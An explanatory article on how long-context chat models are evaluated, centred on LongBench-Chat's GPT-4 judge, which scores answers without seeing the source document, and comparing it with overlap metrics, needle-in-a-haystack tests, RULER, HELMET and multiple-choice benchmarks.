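# Judged evaluation of long-context chat models: LongBench-Chat and the measurement of human preference

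## Long documents, chat models and scores given by a judge

Judged evaluation measures how well a language model answers open-ended questions. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer or picks the better of two. Researchers use this method when a question can have many good answers and no program can check them against a key. *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) extended it to long documents with LongBench-Chat, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of scoring the answers) in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judges answers to fifty questions about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The "alignment" in the paper's title refers only to getting models to do what users ask and give answers that users like, not to the rest of AI safety.

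### Tokens and context windows

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. Google, in *Understand and count tokens*, estimates that a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic, in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. By these estimates, the longest texts in LongBench-Chat, at about 100,000 tokens, run to some 70,000 words or 250 pages, about the length of a novel.

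The context is all the text a model receives with a request, which here is a long document and a short question about it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. It must also hold the answer and any reasoning the model writes first, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its Claude models.

Context windows have grown fast. When Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier test of long-document understanding in *LongBench*, most models could handle only a few thousand tokens. Google's limit was 32,000 until Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to as much as a million, according to Google's *What is a long context window?* In late 2026, leading models usually have windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists one million for Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000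 can be input. The website AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, input and output combined, though people who use the Gemini app without a paid plan get only 32,000.

Every text in LongBench-Chat would therefore fit into one of these windows about ten times over, but that does not show whether the model uses the contents well.

### From base model to chat model

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a huge amount of existing text. This training gives it a lot of knowledge but leaves it awkward to talk to. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because the text it was trained on includes lists of questions.

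Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, is the first remedy. Developers collect pairs of an instruction x and a good response y, and train the model to make the response more probable. In symbols, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response only. The model gets no credit for predicting the instruction. With long documents this makes for very lopsided examples, because x contains the whole document and y may be a paragraph. For LongAlign, Bai and colleagues built 10,000 such pairs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens each, and they had another model, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, write both the questions and the answers.

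Preference training usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict which answers people will like. The developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The LongAlign models went through only the first stage of training, and Bai and colleagues left RLHF on long documents to future work.

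Both steps change how a model answers much more than what it knows, and scores on ordinary exams can stay almost the same. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while its score from a model judge rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten.

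### Why counting shared words fails

The cheap way to score an answer is to compare it with a reference answer written by a person who has read the document. LongBench's 21 datasets average 6,711 words per text in English, and Bai and colleagues thought human raters and calls to commercial models too expensive at that length, so they had a program score every answer against a reference. The program checked for an exact match on tasks with a single right output, such as counting the distinct passages in a set with repeats. It used F1 for most questions about documents and ROUGE-L for summaries.

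F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are. ROUGE-L is similar but is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

This works tolerably when the reference is a name or a date. The people who wrote new questions for LongBench aimed for definitive answers for exactly that reason. It goes wrong as soon as there are several ways to say something. Take a question about who pays for repairs under a lease:

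- Reference answer: The tenant must pay for the repairs.
- Model's answer: The cost falls on whoever rents the flat.

The model's answer is correct, but its F1 is zero because it shares no word with the reference answer except "the", which scoring programs usually ignore. The wrong answer "The landlord must pay for the repairs" gets an F1 of 0.8.

Overlap metrics such as F1 and ROUGE are even less reliable when answers are long. If a chat model repeats a five-word reference answer exactly and then adds 95 words of useful explanation, none of them in the reference, recall is perfect but precision is 5% and F1 falls below 0.1. Chat models often answer this way. *LongAlign*, which tests the LongBench group's own chat models, replaces F1 and ROUGE with GPT-4 ratings even on the original LongBench tasks, because the models' responses had become too long for those metrics.

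### The model judge

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, did the most to establish the alternative. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can't score such responses against an answer key, and human judges are slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tried strong chat models as judges. They reasoned that RLHF had already trained these models to reflect much of what people prefer.

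In a test of this approach, GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers from six models. The human raters cast about 3,000 votes. When both judges in a comparison picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

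Bai and colleagues cite this result as one reason for using GPT-4 on LongBench-Chat. The result is good, but it came from a much easier setting. MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*), and a rater could read the question and both answers in a few minutes, with no long document to read first.

Chen and colleagues also give a tidy definition of what a judge does. It is a function that takes an instruction and some content, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. The content can take three forms:

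- Pointwise judging: the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a label.
- Pairwise judging: it sees two answers and picks the better, or declares a tie.
- Listwise judging: it sees several answers and ranks them.

Pairwise judging is better at catching small differences, but comparing n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. Pointwise judging needs only one verdict per answer, which is why it is common in large benchmarks, and LongBench-Chat uses it. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes, so a 6.2 from one judge need not mean the same thing as a 6.2 from another.

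The instruction contains the original question and can include aids, the most important of which is a reference answer. F1 also requires a reference answer, but a model judge can recognise a paraphrase of it. Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of how much a reference helps, using ten mathematics questions and showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference, that fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 had written the reference itself in a separate step, so it could solve the problems but was misled by the answers it was judging.

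A scored example is another answer to the same question, together with the rating a person gave it. In what papers call "few-shot" judging, such examples show the judge what a 3 or an 8 looks like. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge must apply. How much a rubric helps depends heavily on the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a rubric raised the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with expert preferences between long research reports from 47% to 71%. On creative writing, it raised agreement only from 53% to 57%, presumably because it is hard to write down what makes a story good.

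### Correct, compliant, preferred

A judge's score can represent three different things. An answer is correct if what it states is true, which for a question about a document means that the document supports it. It is compliant if it does what the user asked, in the requested form. It is preferred if people would choose it over the alternative. These three properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

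Zheng and colleagues open their paper with an example that happens to show the difference between answering correctly and following instructions. The first question is a multiple-choice item on what follows when the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and it asks for the answer only. LLaMA-13B, a base model, replied with a sentence saying that the Fed does this to increase the money supply, which is correct but ignores the requested format. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B, gave only the correct option. The follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated itself, while Vicuna wrote three fluent paragraphs, which GPT-4 as judge preferred and called "relevant and accurate".

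They are not accurate. According to the first paragraph, interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds. Such purchases usually raise bond prices and push interest rates down. Most people would still reasonably pick Vicuna's answer over LLaMA's, because LLaMA's is useless, but that preference is not evidence that the economics in Vicuna's answer is right.

The same split appears with long documents. Bai and colleagues gave three of their models the LongAlign paper itself and asked each to describe it in a rap. The two smaller models wrote good prose summaries. Only the largest wrote a rap, though it did not rhyme. A judge who looked only for factual errors would find little wrong with the two responses that ignored the request.

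*JudgeBench* (2024) shows how far judging preference can be from judging correctness. It consists of pairs of answers to questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one answer is objectively right and the other wrong. GPT-4o, prompted to work out its own answer first, chose the right one 56.57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and the questions are hard, so the result does not indicate what judges can do now. It does show that a figure like the 85% on MT-Bench does not establish a judge's grasp of the facts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number. The separate qualities cannot be recovered from it.

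A long document makes correctness harder to judge than preference or compliance. A reader can say which of two answers looks better without opening the document, and can judge compliance mostly from the question and the answer. But checking whether an answer about a 100,000-token document is correct seems to require reading the document, which takes a person between four and five hours at 250 words a minute. Searching can shorten the work when the answer makes a definite claim and the rater only has to find the passage behind it. It is much less help in finding what an answer leaves out. If a clause on page 212 of a contract cancels the one that the answer cites, a rater who has not read page 212 will see nothing wrong.

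In January 2024, Bai and colleagues thought that no existing model could judge answers from the long text itself, so they gave the judge an expert's reference answer instead of the document. Judge models in late 2026 can fit the whole document in their context. But a judge that works from the document needs the same reading ability that the benchmark is supposed to test.

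## Finding a fact and writing the answer people prefer

A retrieval benchmark tests whether a model can find and repeat a given piece of information in a long context. Developers like such tests because a program can score them and the text can be any length. Some leading models now get almost everything right on them. The main argument for judged evaluation is that a model that can find any sentence in a document can still write poor answers about it.

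### Needles and haystacks

The best-known retrieval benchmark is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. Bai and colleagues used it to compare models trained on different amounts of long data. It works like this:

1. Take a long filler text, the haystack. Bai and colleagues used essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, at lengths from 1,000 to 60,000 tokens.
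2. Insert an unrelated sentence, the needle, at one of ten depths between the beginning and the end. Theirs recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. Ask the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.
4. Score how well the reply matches the needle, and repeat for every combination of length and depth.

The results form a grid, with length along one side and depth along the other, so a weakness in the middle of long texts appears as a patch of failures.

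This is about as easy as retrieval gets. A sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays on start-ups, and the question repeats half of its words. The prompt, which Bai and colleagues took from Anthropic, also begins the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", so the model only has to copy the sentence.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built thirteen harder tasks of four kinds:

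- Retrieval: each needle assigns a "magic number" to a keyword. Other needles may give numbers for similar keywords, or several numbers for the same keyword, all of which the model must return. In the hardest version the haystack consists entirely of needles.
- Tracing: one line sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, and another sets X3 equal to X2. The model must list every variable with the value 12345, although only one line contains that number.
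- Aggregation: the model gets a very long list of words and must name the most frequent ones, so no part of the text is filler.
- Question answering: the paragraph that answers an ordinary factual question sits among unrelated paragraphs from the same dataset.

A program scores all of this by checking which expected strings occur in the reply. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the plain needle test. Across all thirteen tasks, GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at the shortest length to 81.2% at the longest, and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B fell from 96.9% to 53.7%. Hsieh and colleagues set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had a claimed window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length. Only Gemini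 1.5 Pro passed at 128,000 tokens, with 94.4%.

When needles filled the whole haystack, the model Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, and it often returned a number located near the correct one in the text. In one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output was copied from the worked example in the prompt. A model from Mistral answered the same task with "the", "an" and "a", which are common words in English but were not in the list. A model with the same faults could answer a question about a contract with a figure from a neighbouring clause, or with information about contracts in general.

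### Retrieval scores in 2026

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is one of the hardest retrieval tests in regular use. The model is given a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular animal. It must reproduce one of the replies, say the third poem, and a program measures how closely its output matches the original. In the eight-needle version, the model must tell eight such replies apart.

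Scores on the second version of this test have risen very quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5%. OpenAI's comparison gives no MRCR scores for the Claude and Gemini models it lists, so only one company's model is clearly near the maximum score.

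Newer models do not always score higher, though. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by thezvi, lists 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 at 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9% for an earlier release. Answer quality may have fallen too, but this test can't establish that, because it measures only whether a model can reproduce the right one of eight near-identical replies.

A perfect needle score doesn't guarantee that a model will handle long inputs reliably. Chroma's *Context Rot* covers 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, which had near-perfect needle scores but became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a string of repeated words. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if long contexts work badly, but the finding fits the earlier pattern in RULER.

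### The case for a judge

The argument for a benchmark like LongBench-Chat has three premises: people ask chat models open-ended questions about long documents, automatic metrics can't score the answers, and easily computed retrieval scores don't predict how good the answers are. If all three hold, a person or a model has to read and judge the answers, and using a model is much cheaper.

It is plausible that people ask open-ended questions, but Bai and colleagues give little evidence of it. They name document questions, summaries and coding as the main uses but cite no data on what users do. They wrote thirty of the fifty questions themselves to resemble real requests and picked the other twenty from an existing dataset, LooGLE. Usage records would help, but they wouldn't be neutral evidence, because what people ask depends on what models do well. Bai and colleagues point out, for example,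 that people rarely hold conversations of hundreds of turns with a model because models have been bad at them.

Many real questions about documents also have short, definite answers, such as when a notice period ends or which dose a trial used. Some LooGLE questions are of this kind and require a calculation or putting events in the right order. Bai and colleagues left out open-ended requests, such as a poem based on the text, because a judge with only a reference answer couldn't score the result. LongBench-Chat therefore covers the questions in between, where an answer takes some writing but two experts could still agree on what it should contain. These are probably a large share of what people want from long documents, although nobody has shown how large.

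The failure of automatic metrics is much better documented. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) scored the same summaries of novels both with ROUGE-L and by having GPT-4o compare the claims in each summary with those in a reference. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 17.0 on ROUGE-L, and Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 16.4. Their claim-based scores were 32.9 and 3.1. GPT-4o was judging its own summaries, but bias towards them can't explain a gap that size, and it gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a slightly higher score, 34.5.

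ROUGE-L scores also did not reflect the benefit of reading more of the book. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's claim-based score rose from 13.6 to 32.9, while its ROUGE-L score changed by barely a point.

This is strong evidence that counting shared words can't score a free-form summary. It isn't a reason to avoid questions that a program can score, and some benchmark makers have concluded that they should ask those instead.

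### What a needle score predicts

The premise that retrieval scores don't predict answer quality is the easiest to test, because it only requires running many models on both kinds of task. Yen and colleagues did this with 35 instruction-tuned models at 128,000 tokens. They ranked the models on each synthetic task and on each group of more realistic ones, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

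ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1.

No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones. The original needle test never exceeded 0.8 with any of them, and the correlation for the overall RULER score stayed below 0.85. These correlations are fairly high, but a rank correlation of 0.8 among 35 models still means that a model's ranks on the two tasks typically differ by about six places. That is enough to distinguish a very weak model from a decent one, but it would help a buyer very little in choosing among the top five.

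The needle test does badly partly because most models scored either nearly 100% or nearly zero, which leaves almost nothing to rank. A few of the scores at 128,000 tokens show how much it can hide:

| Model | Needle test | Questions over retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
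| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o and the small Llama model have the same needle score, but their scores differ widely when they have to write an answer and cite a source for each sentence. Gemini and Qwen2 also have nearly the same needle score, although one is among the best models in the study and the other barely works. Gemini's needle score of 36.2 is odd, given its 94.4% on RULER at the same length. It may well reflect a quirk of the prompt or the output format, in which case needle scores can also misrepresent how well a model retrieves facts.

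The best predictor Yen and colleagues found is also a retrieval test, which complicates their study's support for judges. In retrieval-augmented question answering, the model answers a question from passages that a search program fetches. Yen and colleagues put the passage with the answer among many others that the search program rated as relevant but that lack the answer. This is much closer to a real document, in which most paragraphs are about the same subject as the question. Scores on one such task, HotpotQA, rose almost linearly with scores on questions about whole novels. Scoring HotpotQA takes no judge, because a program checks whether the reply contains the right answer. Yen and colleagues recommend these tasks for quick checks during development, and the full range of tasks for a proper evaluation.

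The premise therefore needs a narrower wording. *Easy* retrieval scores are poor predictors, and retrieval among convincing distractors is a fairly good one.

The argument for judges also needs evidence about which of two answers people prefer, and Yen and colleagues didn't measure that. Their realistic tasks include sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories and ranking search results, and a program scores most of them. If needle scores predict these tasks only moderately, they probably don't predict preference any better, but that is an inference. Scores for answering with citations and for learning from many examples also had low correlations with scores on most of the other realistic tasks, so a good score from a judge on one kind of long task doesn't guarantee good scores on the others.

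All 35 models date from around 2024, and many of them performed very poorly at 128,000 tokens. A plain needle test should predict even less among the leading models of late 2026. If every model scores 100%, they all tie, and the correlation with any other measure is undefined.

### Two sets of training data

Rank correlations are calculated across models that differ in size, maker and training. *LongAlign* contains a cleaner comparison. Bai and colleagues trained a single base model, ChatGLM3-6B with its context window extended to 64,000 tokens, on the same short conversations plus one of several sets of long examples. One set was their own LongAlign-10k, written by Claude and based on nine sources, including books, encyclopedias, code and web pages. Another was LongAlpaca-12k, an older dataset with 9,000 long examples, all based on academic papers and books, and 3,000 short ones.

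| Long training data | LongBench-Chat (1–10) | Single-document questions (0–100) | Multi-document questions (0–100) | Summaries (0–100) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 58.7 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 5.34 |
| LongAlign-10k | 6.21 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 5.50 |
| LongAlpaca-12k | 4.46 | 65.8 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 4.93 |

The three middle columns are tasks from the original LongBench. LongAlign scores 1.75 points out of ten higher than LongAlpaca on LongBench-Chat, but a developer who looked only at those three columns would slightly prefer LongAlpaca or consider the two tied.

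GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, so this is not a case of a judge noticing what exact matching misses. LongBench's questions mostly have brief, definite answers, and GPT-4 rated the replies on a three-point scale (wrong, partly correct, or correct and comprehensive). It rated summaries on a five-point scale. LongBench-Chat has longer documents and a ten-point scale, and its prompt includes helpfulness and relevance as criteria along with correctness. A model that gives the right fact in an unhelpful way can therefore get full marks on the three-point scale but a middling score on the ten-point one.

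Bai and colleagues attribute LongAlpaca's edge on LongBench mainly to two datasets, one built from Wikipedia and one from novels and film scripts, which they say resemble LongAlpaca's training texts. That explains only part of the edge, since LongAlpaca has no Wikipedia articles and LongAlign does. Similarity between training data and benchmark could also explain LongAlign's lead on LongBench-Chat. The same team designed both the LongAlign data and LongBench-Chat, and it prompted Claude for summaries, reasoning and information extraction, much the same kinds of request it put in the benchmark.

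MT-Bench is a useful check because other people wrote it and its questions are short. The LongAlpaca model scored 4.93 on it, worse than the model trained without any long data. Yet it had the highest scores on four multiple-choice exams, including 47.1 against LongAlign's 45.5 on MMLU. The LongAlpaca data seems to have made the model slightly better at questions with definite answers and worse at conversation. The exam margins are small enough to be noise, but the lower MT-Bench score makes it less likely that LongBench-Chat scores merely reflect similarity to its makers' own training data.

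The comparison is between single training runs of one six-billion-parameter model. It shows that the choice of benchmark can decide which dataset looks better, even with the same judge, but it doesn't establish which benchmark is closer to what users want. Retrieval ability and LongBench-Chat scores sometimes improved together. When Bai and colleagues increased the LongAlign data from zero to 10,000 examples, errors on the needle test fell and the LongBench-Chat score rose.

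### Questions that need no judge

The alternative is to ask only questions that a program can mark. Some of the same researchers did this in *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024). They made all 503 questions multiple-choice because they considered F1 and ROUGE unreliable, and model judges expensive and possibly biased.

These multiple-choice questions test more than finding a fact in a long text, and the rules barred simple look-ups. The 97 contributors wrote them about documents of 8,000 to two million words that they had read or used themselves. In one type of question, the model must identify the killer or the motive in a detective novel. After a contributor wrote a question, three language models tried it, and if all three got it right, the contributor had to make it harder. When the researchers checked a sample of 70 questions, 68 were completely correct.

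With multiple-choice questions, two laboratories that run the same model and get the same letters will compute the same score, whichever judge model is in use, and human experts can take the same test under a time limit. Saving money is a weaker reason to use them, since a full run of LongBench-Chat cost about a dollar in GPT-4 fees, while collecting the questions for LongBench v2 cost 100,000 yuan and took more than two months.

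With four options per question, a model can score about 25% by guessing. If it finds the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 1)/3. GPT-4o's score of 50.1% then corresponds to finding about a third of the answers. Without the documents, it still scored 33.1% overall and 40.0% on questions about single documents, some of which were probably in its training data. The formula is too simple, since a model can often rule out one or two options, but the useful range of the scale is clearly narrower than 0 to 100%.

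The options also give away part of the task. Suppose a tenant asks who pays for a broken boiler, and the fourth option reads "the landlord, unless the tenant failed to report the fault within 14 days". A model given this option can look for a reporting deadline. The tenant's own question contains no such hint, and a model that doesn't check for a deadline will write a confident answer that omits it. Multiple choice measures whether a model can recognise the right answer, but not whether it would have produced that answer itself, left out the exception or invented a clause.

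Multiple-choice tests leave out some kinds of request altogether. In LongBench v2's translation questions, the model chooses the best of four translations instead of writing its own, and there is no obvious way to turn "summarise this report for my boss" into four options. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) keeps some of these requests by mixing task types. Its leaderboard combines two RULER question-answering tasks, a multiple-choice test on novels, MRCR, and a single task, summarising novels, that requires the model to write at greater length.

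Rule-checked instruction tests let the model write freely, but the request includes conditions that a program can verify, such as exactly five bullet points, a section number after each, and no bullet over twenty words. LIFBench (2024) applies this method to long inputs. The checks are exact and cost almost nothing to run. They also measure compliance, which multiple-choice tests almost completely ignore and which deserves its own score. In HELMET's citation tasks, correct answers and valid citations were not strongly correlated, and Yen and colleagues concluded that recalling facts and following instructions are separate abilities.

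However, a program can only check requirements that someone has written as rules. "Explain this to a colleague who missed the meeting" contains nothing to count, and a reply with five short bullets and five section numbers passes even if every bullet is false. It would make sense to have a program check the format first, then have a judge assess only whether the five points are correct and whether they are the most important ones.

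## How LongBench-Chat scores an answer without showing the judge the document

In LongBench-Chat, the model under test reads the long document, but the judge, GPT-4, does not. GPT-4 gets only the question, an expert's reference answer, three other answers with human ratings, and the answer it has to rate. Judging therefore takes little compute, but GPT-4 can't check the answer against the document, so it has to guess whether a statement is true when the expert's answer doesn't cover it.

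### The fifty questions

Forty of the questions are in English and ten are in Chinese. Bai and colleagues wrote thirty of the fifty, including all ten in Chinese. The other twenty come from the part of LooGLE where an answer depends on passages far apart in the text, and they are about Wikipedia pages and film scripts from after 2022.

To keep models from answering from memory, Bai and colleagues avoided popular texts, which a model may have seen many times in training, and questions that a model could answer without reading the text. They don't report how models score without the documents, so there is no direct measure of how well this worked. They also avoided very open-ended requests, to make answers easier to judge.

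Experts then read each text in full and wrote the reference answers, and at least two experts verified each one. This is the most laborious step. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives the average length of the texts as 35,571 words, counting each Chinese character as a word. At 250 words a minute, one text takes nearly two and a half hours to read, and fifty take about 120 hours. The experts do this only once, however many models people test afterwards.

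If a document is too long for a model's context window, Bai and colleagues cut out the middle. A model with a 32,000-token window gets roughly the first 16,000 and the last 16,000 tokens of a 100,000-token text, so it never receives about two thirds of the text. The judge's prompt doesn't mention the cut, so a model that never received the decisive paragraph can get the same low rating as one that received it and overlooked it. This is fair for comparing products, since a user would get an equally bad answer from either, but it is less useful for finding out why a model fails. Bai and colleagues found that models with windows of 32,000 tokens or less tended to do badly.

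### What the judge's prompt contains

For each answer, a program fills in a fixed template and sends it to GPT-4. The prompt has five parts, in this order:

1. The instructions. GPT-4 is to act as an impartial judge and consider correctness, which has high priority, as well as helpfulness, accuracy and relevance. Four scoring principles follow. GPT-4 must compare the answer with the reference answer, find all errors and consider how much they matter, assess how directly the answer helps the user, and examine any additional information. It must deduct points if that information is incorrect or irrelevant.
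2. The question, without the document.
3. The reference answer.
4. Three scored examples. The program shuffles their order in each run.
5. The answer to rate. GPT-4 must reply with a whole number from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, which the program can then read off.

Bai and colleagues rated 150 answers by hand to give GPT-4 scored examples. Without these, GPT-4 would have to judge on its own whether an answer with two of four key points deserves a 4 or a 7. The examples brought its ratings closer to those of human raters.

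Under the second principle, GPT-4 must identify all errors, but it has to reply with only a number, so it cannot write the errors down before choosing a score. When Zhang and colleagues designed their own scoring method later that year, they had the judge write an analysis before scoring to make the scores more reliable.

Bai and colleagues have GPT-4 rate everything twice and average the results. If s₍q,₁₎ and s₍q,₂₎ are the two ratings for question q, the model's final score is

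S = (1/50) Σ (s₍q,₁₎ + s₍q,₂₎)/2,

where the sum runs over the fifty questions. A model that gets everything wrong scores 1, not 0. The second run reduces the effect of randomness in GPT-4's ratings, and shuffling the examples reduces any effect of their order. Neither helps with a mistake that GPT-4 makes both times.

Scoring the answers to all fifty questions once takes about 32,000 tokens, or 640 per question, almost all of them input. This cost about $0.96 in early 2024. The fixed instructions and labels probably take up 250 to 300 of the tokens for each question. The rest cover the question, the reference answer, the three examples and the answer being scored, so a typical answer can't have been much longer than a short paragraph.

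The average document is more than fifty times as long as the whole prompt. If GPT-4 had received the documents too, each run would have taken at least 1.8 million tokens and, at the same price per token, cost more than $50.

### Why GPT-4 did not get the document

Bai and colleagues withheld the document because they doubted that any model could yet judge well from a long text, not because of cost. Claude 2.1 had a context window of 200,000 tokens, enough for any text in the benchmark. They trusted it to write their training data, but one bad answer among 10,000 training examples does little harm, whereas a judge's misreading directly affects a model's score.

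Some later evidence supports the decision to withhold the document. Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, the full document along with a LongBench-Chat question and two answers, and had it pick the better one. On 464 pairs, it agreed with the human choice 57.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that did not use the document reached 58.3%. The task was hard because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were often similar, but GLM-4 still seems to have gained very little from having the text.

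This reason made sense at the time, but it no longer justifies withholding the document from a judge. Researchers now test judges that are given the long text. For example, each item in Long-RewardBench, a benchmark from *LongRM* (2025), includes the context, the question and the competing answers.

### The rule about extra details in L-Eval

*L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) scored long-document answers this way before LongBench-Chat did. It contains more than 2,000 questions about 508 documents of 3,000 to 200,000 tokens. A program could score the closed questions, such as multiple choice. More than a thousand of the questions were open-ended, and An and colleagues used GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to judge answers to a selection of them.

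L-Eval's judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed opponent, a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window. It compares each pair in both orders, and a tie counts as half a win. On the 96 questions that GPT-4 judged, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 had 96 wins and 42 ties in 192 comparisons, so its win rate was (96 + 21)/192, or 60.9%.

An and colleagues pointed out that earlier work assumed the judge was a "super model" that could work out the right answer itself. This is realistic for short questions, as when GPT-4 wrote its own reference answers for Zheng and colleagues, but GPT-4 can't work out what is in a contract it hasn't read. If the judge isn't shown the document, the reference answer is no longer just an aid, because it is the judge's only information about what the document says.

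Model judges tend to prefer long, detailed answers. An and colleagues also expected this known bias to get worse, because a judge that can't check the details has even less reason to mark an answer down for them. They therefore told the judge that details missing from the reference answer "cannot be considered as advantages" and must not sway its judgment.

Their other remedy was to tell the model under test how long the reference answer was, for instance by adding that a 50-word summary is needed. This leaves the model little room for extra details. It also changed the verdicts a lot. With GPT-4 as the judge, Claude's win rate rose from 45.7% to 61.4% on summaries of hotel reviews but fell from 69.0% to 57.8% on questions about stories.

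LongBench-Chat has a more ambitious rule, which requires GPT-4 to make sure that additional information is correct rather than ignore it. But nothing in the prompt allows GPT-4 to do that. Bai and colleagues gave the human raters in their validation study a workable version of the rule by telling them to look in the original text for evidence of any point in an answer that was missing from the reference.

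### Four answers to a question about a contract

An invented example shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the document is a 60,000-token contract between a customer and a supplier. The question is when the customer can end the contract early and how much notice it must give. According to the expert's reference answer, the customer can do so after the first year, with 90 days' written notice. Four models answer:

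- Answer A gives the same two facts as the reference.
- Answer B gives the same two facts and adds that the customer must pay for work already done. The contract does contain this clause, but the expert left it out.
- Answer C gives the same two facts and adds that the customer must return all equipment within 30 days. The contract contains no such clause.
- Answer D gives the notice period as 60 days, because an amendment near the end of the contract shortened it.

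For A, B and C, assume that the reference is correct. For D, assume that the amendment exists and the expert missed it.

| Answer | Checked against the contract | Checked against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Matches |
| B | Correct, and more complete than the reference | Matches, plus one statement that the judge can't check |
| C | Partly invented | Matches, plus one statement that the judge can't check |
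| D | Correct | Contradicts it |

A lawyer with the contract would probably rate B highest, accept A, and mark C down sharply, because a client might act on the invented duty. GPT-4 has no sound basis for rating B above C. It also can't tell D from an answer that made up the amendment.

A better judge model would not solve this, because the rating depends only on the question, the reference answer, the scored examples and the answer being rated, not on the document. Suppose a second contract contained the equipment clause but not the payment clause, so that C was right and B was wrong. The question, reference answer and examples could be the same for both contracts. Any judge would then have to give each answer the same rating for both contracts, apart from random variation, and so would rank B and C in the wrong order for at least one contract.

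Even without the document, GPT-4 can use general knowledge of contracts to mark down an absurd addition, such as a duty to pay in gold coins. But the clauses that language models invent are usually ordinary, because the models learned from ordinary contracts, so they pass a plausibility check. A scored example could also help if it mentioned the payment clause and had a high rating. But each example has only one score for the whole answer, so GPT-4 can't determine which statement earned or lost points.

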